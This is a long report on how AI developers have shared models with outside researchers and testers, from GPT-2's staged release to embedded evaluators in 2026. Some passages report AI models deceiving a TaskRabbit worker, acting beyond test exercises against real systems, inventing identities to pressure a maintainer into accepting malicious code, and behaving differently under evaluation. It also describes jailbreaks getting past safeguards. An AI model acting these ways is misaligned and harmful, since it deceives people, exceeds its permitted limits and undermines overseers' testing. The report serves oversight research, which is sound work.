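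Whole papers were harder to classify. Rodriguez and colleagues first flagged a paper if any single paragraph looked machine-written. This caught nearly every tampered paper, but only about 55% of the flagged papers had been tampered with, compared with 50% of all papers in the test. Long papers were especially prone to false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per paragraph, a genuine paper of 40 paragraphs would have an 87% chance of at least one. Ignoring short paragraphs, where most errors occurred, raised accuracy to 98% for entirely machine-written papers. Accuracy was 67% for papers with one fake paragraph, and the detector missed most of them.

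The University of Oregon seems to have published nothing from the partnership. OpenAI's report mentions the university's bias probes only as work under way, and the bias findings in the report are OpenAI's own. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-2 tended to associate "criminal" with men and "God" with Christianity. It found no statistically significant difference between the two largest versions in bias about gender, race or religion.

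### Does a defender need the generator itself?

Zellers and colleagues thought that the best defence against a text generator was the generator itself. They built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and then fine-tuned it to recognise such text. The largest version identified the output of Grover models with 92% accuracy. They also tried the two smallest versions of GPT-2 as detectors, and the larger one did better. They argued that developers should release large models because, if the strongest generators make the strongest detectors, withholding them deprives defenders of the best detectors.

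OpenAI's experiments partly contradicted this. RoBERTa consistently beat a GPT-2 model of the same capacity at detecting GPT-2's text. A generator reads from left to right because it has to predict the next word, while RoBERTa can use the words on both sides. This makes RoBERTa better at judging finished text but less useful for producing it, so a developer could publish a good detector without publishing a good generator. OpenAI also pointed out that releasing a generator allows misuse at once, whereas the defences built from it will be imperfect. Releasing a detector carries some risk too, because someone can keep rewriting a text until it passes.

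OpenAI's result still left defenders needing some access, because RoBERTa had to be trained on GPT-2's output. Detectors trained on text from the smaller models did worse on text from the larger ones, while training on the largest model's text worked well for all sizes. CTEC likewise noted that Grover's detector improved rapidly after training on even small amounts of another model's text. A defender facing an unmodified GPT-2 therefore needed many samples of the largest version's output, which OpenAI had published in May, but did not need the weights. The Grover group had a stronger case when attackers fine-tuned the model, because defenders who can also fine-tune it can prepare for variants that no published sample covers.

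### What the studies needed

Several outside researchers needed only the smaller public versions of GPT-2. *GLTR* (2019) describes a tool that colours each word of a text according to how likely the smallest GPT-2 would have been to choose it. The tool could detect text from the unreleased 1.5-billion-parameter version because that model's word choices were unusually predictable. It raised untrained readers' accuracy at recognising machine-written text from 54% to 72%. By July 2019, Adelani and colleagues had fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write convincing fake reviews for Yelp and Amazon, which showed, without any special access, that fine-tuning makes misuse easier.

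| Work | What the researchers used | Did they need the withheld model? |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell's October survey | Stories that OpenAI generated from a chosen sentence | Yes, but only its output |
| CTEC's extremist models | Weights, for fine-tuning | No, a public size would have served |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | Samples from every size | Only its output, which was public from May |
| GLTR | Weights of the smallest version | Only a few samples, to demonstrate the tool |
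| Rodriguez and colleagues | Weights of the 355-million version | No |

Cornell's comparison was the only partner result that depended on something the public lacked, and it needed only an interface or a file of stories. No published finding seems to have required the largest model's weights, which were the riskiest thing to share.

Neither partner measured how much more dangerous the largest model would be than the smaller ones after fine-tuning, which was the question that most needed early access to the weights. CTEC's report compares fine-tuned copies with ordinary GPT-2, but doesn't compare sizes. Cornell compared sizes, but without fine-tuning. If CTEC had fine-tuned each size on the same material and compared the results, it could have estimated how much the largest model would add to an extremist's abilities.

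### The November decision

OpenAI cited only one partner's results, Cornell's, as a reason to release the last model. It released the model even though CTEC had found a workable way to produce propaganda that existing detectors mostly missed.

OpenAI also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, which probably mattered more. It had monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. People there had talked about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no code or instructions for doing so, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Those who discussed misuse also showed little technical understanding. OpenAI admitted that this monitoring would miss governments and sophisticated criminals, the groups it considered most able to misuse the model.

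It is hard to tell whether the partners affected the release. In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model "in a few months" and wrote that a partner's findings could plausibly alter its plans, but it did not specify which findings would do so. It released the model eleven weeks later. Other groups had released comparable models by the autumn, so even if a bad result from Cornell had led OpenAI to keep withholding the model, people could largely have got the same thing elsewhere.

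## 2020 to 2023: hosted access, access by application and a leak

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to a limited group of users. This time it gave its research partners hosted access instead of copies of the weights. The largest version has about 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. Meta, by contrast, gave the weights of models of similar ability to researchers who applied for them, and in March 2023 somebody posted one family of these models on a public forum.

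### Applying to use GPT-3

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for hosting GPT-3 instead of publishing it. Selling access would help pay for its research, and few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves. Only the third reason concerned misuse. If a use turned out to be harmful, OpenAI could change who had access and what they could use the model for.

Businesses had to pass a review before launching a product built on GPT-3. OpenAI asked who would use the product, how the business would deal with misuse, and how open-ended the product was. It considered a product riskier if it wrote unlimited text on any subject than if it had a fixed topic or a person checked its output.

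Academics could apply to a separate programme for free use. By September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants, and OpenAI had admitted very few, giving priority to research on fairness and representation. The first results came from the Middlebury Institute, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, where Zellers's group had built its own text generator a year earlier after failing to get GPT-2's weights.

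Hosting made it easier to add partners, because OpenAI no longer had to trust each one with a copy of the model. Cameron, a senior OpenAI employee interviewed by Shevlane, later counted more than 15 universities on the programme, compared with four research groups for GPT-2. In November 2021 OpenAI stopped requiring approval for research and personal use. It still did not give researchers the weights, although it had announced in September 2020 that it was licensing the model to Microsoft for its own products (OpenAI, 2020).

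### Extremist text from a few examples

CTEC, the terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing in 2019. The training took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer, and everything written by the copy trained on mass shooters' manifestos sounded like a manifesto. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, found that GPT-3 needed no such training, because it would continue the pattern of a few examples in the user's prompt.

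The researchers prompted GPT-3 with threads from a neo-Nazi forum, antisemitic comments in Russian, the opening of a mass shooter's manifesto and questions about extremist groups. They took each sample from the first or second attempt at a prompt, to avoid choosing only the most striking ones.

Their clearest comparison involved QAnon, an American conspiracy theory whose followers believe that a government insider is exposing a secret elite. When McGuffie and Newhouse asked GPT-3 whether this insider was really a military intelligence official, it answered that there was no evidence for it. They then repeated the question after giving GPT-3 three other questions with conspiratorial answers. This time it answered yes, and it answered questions about vaccines in the same conspiratorial way. In the forum test, GPT-3 continued a thread, writing as several users, and then started new threads.

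McGuffie and Newhouse assessed the risk using four features of radicalising material: it builds a group identity, makes a movement look large and active, works in anonymous forums, and repeats a consistent story. But they gave no scores and did not show the texts to outside readers. The study is good evidence that extremist text had become much easier to produce, but it provides little evidence about whether that text would recruit anyone. CTEC had planned to survey readers about its GPT-2 texts in 2019, and still listed a survey as future work in 2020.

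McGuffie and Newhouse called OpenAI's precautions strong and worried more about copycat models that lacked them. But OpenAI had given them permission to generate this material, and they report no attempt to generate it without permission, as an unapproved user would have to.

### Georgetown's six disinformation tasks

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, also received free access. Its researchers worked with GPT-3 for six months, according to WIRED's *GPT-3 Can Write Disinformation Now—and Dupe Human Readers*. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, which CSET published on 19 May 2021, tested the model on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns, often with a person writing the prompts and choosing among the results.

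| Task | What CSET found |
|---|---|
| Write many short posts on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Turn a headline into a medium-length story | Good, and more consistent after fine-tuning |
| Rewrite a news article to favour one side | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Invent material for a conspiracy theory | Easily copied QAnon's style; effect on followers unknown |
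| Write divisive messages for a religious or racial group | Credible within minutes when a person helped; used stereotypes and racist language |
| Change people's opinions | Shifted survey answers when a person chose the messages |

For the rewriting task, the researchers used five Associated Press articles. Infosecurity Magazine (2021) reported that readers found GPT-3's versions less authentic than the originals. For the last task, GPT-3 wrote arguments for and against withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China, and the researchers surveyed about 1,700 people. The share who opposed sanctions doubled among those who read five short messages.

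This result differs from the GPT-2 experiment by Kreps, McCain and Brundage, in which false stories about immigration hardly changed readers' views on policy. The reason may be that fewer people had firm opinions about sanctions on China. A person had also picked the arguments in CSET's messages, so its result applies to a propagandist working with the model, as CSET intended. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues later made a more direct comparison in *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), and found articles by GPT-3 nearly as persuasive as six real ones from covert foreign campaigns.

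Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reports CSET's view that no existing system, including GPT-3, could do all the work of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 American election. Andrew Lohn of CSET said GPT-3 was too large for any single graphics chip. A big campaign would be too expensive for an individual hacker, but not for a powerful state.

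CSET advised defenders to look for the fake accounts that spread propaganda, because the text was too hard to tell from human writing. Platforms could find those accounts without access to GPT-3, so the early access improved estimates of the threat more than it produced new defences. But CTEC and CSET needed the withheld model to make those estimates, since the public had nothing as capable in 2020.

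### What a host can prevent, observe and withdraw

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) used GPT-3 to argue that developers should usually let others use a model but keep the weights, because a model is both information and a tool. Anyone who receives the information can use the tool for anything, and the developer cannot remove only the harmful part. Microsoft tried to limit the harm from DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to make it write. Users who found a substitute for that code had the whole chatbot, while the release was useless to everyone else.

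A developer that hosts a model can decide which uses to allow. OpenAI allowed people to use GPT-3 to extract keywords, banned spam, and considered social media posts case by case. With GPT-2, it could only decide when to release each size of the model, and a smaller model is worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. Hosting also makes a model harder to copy. A rival can train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, but quotas limit how many outputs it can collect.

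The host can also see what users do. In April 2021 OpenAI noticed that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. It asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players then complained about privacy and about false alarms, such as the filter flagging the phrase "8-year-old laptop".

In the summer of 2020, OpenAI failed to notice that Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, was using GPT-3 through a PhD student who had agreed to run his prompts. Porr, who had no access himself, posted about one self-help article a day for two weeks without saying that a machine had written them, and then chose to stop. One article became the top post on Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Shevlane explains that whether a text counts as misuse can depend on where someone posts it, which the host may not see. Another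 interviewee thought it would be easy to pose as a researcher studying fake news while running a fake-news factory from the same account. CTEC's and CSET's requests would probably have looked much like an attacker's, so OpenAI had to rely on knowing who they were.

A developer that hosts its model can stop a use that proves harmful. This lets it correct early mistakes, which matters because people often understand a technology's effects only once it is too widespread to change. The staged release of GPT-2 lacked this advantage because every step was permanent. However, a company has a financial reason not to ban a use it previously allowed, because the ban would hurt paying customers. It also cannot take back text that people have already generated.

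### What researchers lose

Researchers have less freedom with a hosted model. A student who worked with one of Shevlane's interviewees had a monthly quota for the largest GPT-3 and had to decide which experiments were worth running. Limits on free use also reflected cost. One university group briefly became GPT-3's third-biggest user, and OpenAI had to tell its members how expensive their experiments were.

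GPT-3's users also could not look inside the model. Connor Leahy, who had rebuilt GPT-2 as an undergraduate, was by then studying openly available models with a group called EleutherAI. The group found that a model's second-to-last layer contained more information about a text's meaning than its final layer. GPT-3's users could not have discovered this, because OpenAI showed them only the model's predictions. OpenAI later let them fine-tune GPT-3, but they still could not alter a chosen connection to see what it did, or compare versions from different stages of training. Without the training data, they also had trouble telling whether GPT-3 had worked out an answer or been trained on it.

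A host's safeguards can also make an experiment's results hard to interpret. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) compared GPT-3 with a model they had built at Meta. In one test of recognising racist and sexist statements, their model scored 0.76 and GPT-3 scored 0.35, where 1 is perfect. They suggested two explanations, which an outside user could not tell apart: social media text in their training data might have helped their model, or OpenAI's service might have added safety controls that changed GPT-3's answers.

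Shevlane nevertheless thinks that hosted access supported a lot of useful research. Outside researchers measured GPT-3's truthfulness and its bias against Muslims, and users got it to write better code than OpenAI's own staff had managed to. Researchers studying how language models work internally can learn a great deal from smaller public models. For work that requires the large model, Shevlane suggests that researchers could send the developer an analysis program to run and receive only the results. Trusted researchers could also get deeper access. This issue came up again when OpenAI invited outsiders to test GPT-4.

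CTEC and CSET could find out what GPT-3 was able to write, but only OpenAI could count what its customers used it for. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of these uses. Shevlane regards this as a missed opportunity, since many products used GPT-3 to search or sort text, which raises different risks from propaganda.

### OPT-175B: weights on request

Zhang and colleagues at Meta built OPT partly because they objected to the limits on access to GPT-3. They argued that the whole research community should define harms such as bias and toxicity, and could do so only if it had models to study. In May 2022 Meta let anyone download versions with up to 66 billion parameters. It offered the largest version, OPT-175B, on request under a non-commercial licence. Academics and people in government, civil society and industry research laboratories could apply.

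OPT-175B performed about as well as GPT-3 on average across 14 language tasks. Meta restricted the weights of this model, the largest version, but published its code and a log of the problems it had during training, which would help others build a similar model. Meta's purpose was therefore broader than preparing defences against misuse.

### LLaMA leaks after about a week

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It again offered the weights for non-commercial research, to much the same groups as before, and said it would approve applications case by case. The models were small for their ability. According to *LLaMA* (2023), the 13-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-3. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 26 gigabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for OPT-175B, which made them easier to store and share.

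On Friday 3 March someone posted a torrent link to LLaMA on the forum 4chan. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that this was a week after Meta began taking requests for access. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no single copy to remove. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone proposed adding the link to Meta's own page for the model on the code-sharing site GitHub.

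Meta did not deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson said that some people had tried to get around the approval process but that the strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". Meta asked GitHub to take down at least one copy on copyright grounds, and that copy went offline, but the torrents kept circulating. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta was in "the worst place of all", because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it.

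On 6 June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks and what it had done to prevent abuse. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Hawley's office, describes Meta's vetting as apparently minimal. According to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*, the senators thought Meta should have expected the model to spread and questioned whether "leak" was the right word.

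Meta did not become more cautious. Fortune (2023) reported in March that Meta would continue its open research, and in July the company openly released the next version of its model, Llama 2 (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023).

The leak shows how quickly a developer can lose control of a model when it shares copies widely. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that each added partner increases the chance of a leak. Careful vetting can lower the risk from each recipient, but the scheme fails if even one of them leaks the model.

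The number of recipients probably doesn't fully explain the leak. Meta had offered OPT-175B on similar terms for ten months, yet Vice called LLaMA the first such model from a major technology company to leak. OPT-175B was harder to run, and people could already pay to use GPT-3, which was about as good. Hobbyists wanted LLaMA and could run it. The risk of a leak therefore probably rises with a model's usefulness, and so do the consequences.

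LLaMA's leak is not evidence that the model caused serious harm, and the early reports and the senators' letter mostly discuss what people might do with it. But the week before the leak was far too short for partners to prepare, given that CSET had needed six months just to study how GPT-3 could be misused.

### Who should choose the recipients?

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, objects to letting developers choose who gets early access. A developer could favour its friends or pick people likely to make its product look good. Those it picks may also keep quiet about unflattering results for fear of losing access. A developer that behaves fairly will still find it hard to prove this.

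There is some evidence that OpenAI showed favouritism in giving access to GPT-3. Shevlane saw a researcher complain on Twitter about not having access, then thank OpenAI's chief technology officer for access the next day. Shevlane got his own access after asking to interview someone at the company. People with contacts or an audience could evidently skip a queue of tens of thousands. The evidence that OpenAI punished criticism is weaker. CTEC showed in 2019 that GPT-2 could produce extremist propaganda, and OpenAI still made CTEC one of the first groups to study GPT-3. But one case cannot show how many other researchers held back criticism.

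The Stanford report proposes that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, choose the recipients. This body would admit people from a wide range of disciplines and parts of society. Because the developer would no longer decide who kept early access, recipients could report bad results more freely. The report also proposes letting auditors use a hosted model, get technical information about how its outputs respond to small changes, and see its training data.

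Such a board might well have given Zellers's group access to GPT-2, since the group was already working on detecting fake news. It could also have judged whether OpenAI's objections to a partner's paper were really about safety, which the GPT-2 contract left OpenAI to decide. GPT-3 would have been harder to manage. If the board had spent 15 minutes on each of 20,000 applications, it would have needed 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. It would have had to sample applications or set simple criteria, and well-connected institutions might have done best under such criteria too.

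For LLaMA, a board could have increased the risk of a leak. Its duty to include many kinds of people would have meant more copies, and a fairly chosen recipient can leak a model just as easily as a favoured one. The proposal therefore suits hosted access much better. The board would still need authority over more than the initial choice of users, because the developer could punish a critic by cutting a quota or switching off an account.

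Shevlane suggests a stronger arrangement in which a central organisation hosts models from many developers and employs experts to decide who can use which capabilities. The organisation could enforce its own decisions, but holding many valuable models in one place would make it an attractive target for thieves.

Taking the decision away from developers leaves open who should control it. Shevlane argues that publishing a model lets people use it but gives them no say in how others do, so openness alone does not make control democratic. The public also has no say in a board's decisions unless it can influence who sits on the board. *Position Paper* (2024), which calls for better rules on access to models, warns that centralising these decisions too much could prevent useful applications and encourage regulators to abuse their power. A board would need standards for deciding who gets access.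 *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) points out that OpenAI's safety policy allowed for restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but included no criteria for trusting them.

In 2026, governments help decide who gets some withheld models, which partly resembles the proposal. This is closer to the Stanford report's federal auditors than to its neutral board. It gives a company less freedom to reward its friends, but a government may also have favourites and may want the model for itself.

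## 2023 to 2026: outside testers and the depth of access they need

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eleven days after LLaMA's weights appeared on 4chan. By then, more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security had tested GPT-4. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a published account of the model's dangers and safeguards, describes how these experts tried to get dangerous help from early versions. OpenAI used their findings to train the model to refuse more requests. CTEC and CSET had published their own studies of GPT-3, but the GPT-4 experts mostly reported to OpenAI, which decided what to make public.

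The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Californian non-profit, studied what GPT-4 might do on its own rather than how people might misuse it. ARC tested whether the model could gather money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and avoid being shut down. It could not, although in one trial it claimed to have poor eyesight and so persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. ARC could not fine-tune the model, and it never tested the final version, which could handle longer texts. Its tests therefore showed only that an earlier GPT-4, used as supplied, failed at these tasks, and a fine-tuned copy or the released model might have done better.

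ARC's testing team became a separate non-profit called METR in December 2023. OpenAI has continued to give outside organisations early checkpoints of its models, which are copies saved during development.

### Governments as testers

The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon founded its own. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, so a company could still release a model that the testers objected to. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

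In autumn 2024, the two institutes ran their first joint pre-release test, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The American team tried publicly available jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and most of them worked. This result applied only to the safeguards built into the model, not to any filters or monitoring that Anthropic ran around it. The institutes cautioned that their time and resources were limited and that longer testing might have found more.

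In the next joint test, of OpenAI's o1, the American institute used 40 public hacking exercises. The model solved 45%, against 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. The difference of four exercises suggests an improvement but is too small to measure it well.

By 2025 the institutes were helping to repair safeguards as well as testing them. OpenAI and Anthropic both described this work that September. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have combined them to take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Some led to engineering changes, others to stricter enforcement or better training for the filters. The institutes also found ways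 to disguise harmful requests so that they got past Anthropic's filters. One of these led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards rather than block only that method.

These results depended a good deal on what the companies shared. The British team worked with unreleased prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards and with versions of the models that did not refuse harmful requests. It could also switch off individual protections to see which one had stopped an attack, which a tester who sees only a refusal has to guess.

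### What testers can learn at each depth

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) uses published work and conversations with researchers to examine what access different kinds of research require. Commercial services let outsiders send prompts, which is enough for studying biased answers or ordinary misuse. Much other research needs more, including the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, the ability to fine-tune the model, a version that does not change, and related versions that differ in only one respect, such as size.

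Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors with only "black-box" access, who can send prompts and read the answers, can reach misleading conclusions. They distinguish this from "white-box" access, which also lets auditors see and alter the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

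| What the tester gets | What the tester can do | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts and read the answers | What could an ordinary user get from the model? |
| A version without safeguards | See answers that the public version refuses | Does the model lack a dangerous ability, or only refuse to use it? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen material | What could a thief do with a stolen copy? |
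| Internal activations | Read and alter the values the model computes while it works | Does the model process a test differently from real use? |
| Documentation and staff | Study training records, earlier tests and monitoring plans | Do the safeguards cover the ways people will use the model? |

White-box access makes the search for weaknesses much more efficient. With prompts alone, a tester looking for a jailbreak tries a wording, reads the answer and tries again. A tester who has the weights can calculate how each small change to the prompt would affect the probability of a forbidden answer, and keep the changes that raise it. Most attackers lack the weights, so attacks found this way can exaggerate what they could do to a hosted model with good security. This is less of a concern if thieves might steal the model or the developer might publish it later, and because attacks developed on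 one model sometimes work on another.

To limit the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises, or submit analyses to be run on a hosted model and receive the results, much as Shevlane had proposed for GPT-3. Auditors in other industries already see trade secrets and are legally bound to keep them confidential.

Outside testers can sometimes work from documents instead of the model itself. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, METR reviewed the method and recommended changes to the experiments. Such a review takes few resources and exposes no weights, but the reviewer relies on the company to carry out the experiments properly.

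It also matters when testers get access. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out three problems with this. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the model could do serious damage in that time. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and testers can't check these by testing the model alone. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being evaluated. Apollo, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that final-stage testing could not have caught a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an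 interest in the argument because it hopes to do embedded evaluations itself.

### When the test itself does harm

A model without safeguards can cause damage during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the British institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic had disabled the model's safeguards against hacking, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it then did for all such tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the model invented identities to press a software project's volunteer maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute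 has found no evidence of real-world harm and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during exercises built by a private evaluation partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. It missed the fourth, which came to light in August while staff were gathering records to share with METR, an outside evaluator.

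Attackers also target testers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and another in which attackers systematically probed its computers. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A tester trusted with several companies' withheld models would be a more attractive target. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of its own staff.

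### Conditions that weaken the findings

Testers have often had little time. GPT-4's testers had about six months, and one of them told the Financial Times in April 2025 that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper reported that OpenAI was by then giving some testers of its o3 model less than a week. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo and the company Pattern Labs had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it planned to release. Early checkpoints give testers more time, but the results may no longer apply to the released model.

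Testers with fewer days of access can do fewer runs, so they are more likely to miss misbehaviour. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of the British institute's runs. With time for only five runs, the institute would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a behaviour occurs only once in a thousand runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Companies also influence what testers publish. In 2019, OpenAI could block papers by its GPT-2 partners on safety grounds, and company approval has remained common. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Even an unused right of approval can shape a report, because testers may leave out passages they expect the company to object to, and readers cannot tell how often this happens.

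Testers can also lose access for criticising companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged in November 2026 that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Job offers can create conflicts of interest too. One member of the METR team then assessing Anthropic had discussed a role there and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work.

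Money can have the same effect. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Anthropic does pay Accenture, the consulting firm it chose as another evaluator in September 2026. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

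### A safe harbour for uninvited researchers

Many people who test models have no agreement with the developer. They use the public version and try to make it misbehave, which terms of service often forbid. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warn that these researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued, and that some avoid the work as a result.

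Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who research in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Many firms already give this protection to security researchers who look for software flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. To help companies tell these accounts from attackers', Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or another independent body could approve researchers beforehand, or that suspended researchers could appeal. Hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

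The proposal would have helped someone who wanted to repeat McGuffie and Newhouse's work on extremist text without OpenAI's permission. It would not have given them access to GPT-3 while the model was closed to the public, because it protects only the use of models that researchers already have access to.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI was published in July 2025. Signatories whose models could pose large-scale risks commit to having qualified independent evaluators test them, in addition to their own staff. A company is exempt if its model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception could cover many cases if few organisations have the skills, or if companies set such restrictive terms that good testers decline.

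Once a model is on the European market, signatories also commit to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, including its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against good-faith testing, and they normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. That limit is a great improvement on the GPT-2 agreement, which set no limit on OpenAI's response time. However, the code leaves room for dispute over what counts as "adequate", and a company that keeps a model off the market does not have to give outsiders this access.

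### Working inside the companies

In early 2026, METR piloted a deeper kind of assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access for the four-week assessment to the most capable models it used internally, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

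In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to having evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as "employee-like" and compares them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank cannot remove, the METR team is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

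METR negotiated the right to publish its reports without an Anthropic veto, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic has not yet extended these terms to its other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, which get less access and more limited rights to publish. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and now heads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

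OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes the work of four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models work covertly against their developers. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, likens Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a news report that OpenAI had earlier considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

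| Evaluator | Access | The company's control over publication | What the evaluator may disclose about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October review of Anthropic's risk report | The private version of the report | Could veto or redact | Whether Anthropic had used these rights |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Employee-like | No veto; can redact non-public information | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them |
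| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff | Can ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Under a further condition quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also makes it harder to report a worried employee's account of something undocumented. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo can at least tell readers that it declined.

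In the pilot described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may publish results only about released models. The public will therefore learn nothing from the pilot about the withheld model, which outsiders have no other way to examine. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will read them.

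Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers said much the same about the programme as a whole. Mowshowitz concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise, though he praises the choice of assessors. These were pilots, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

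### Evidence withheld from the public

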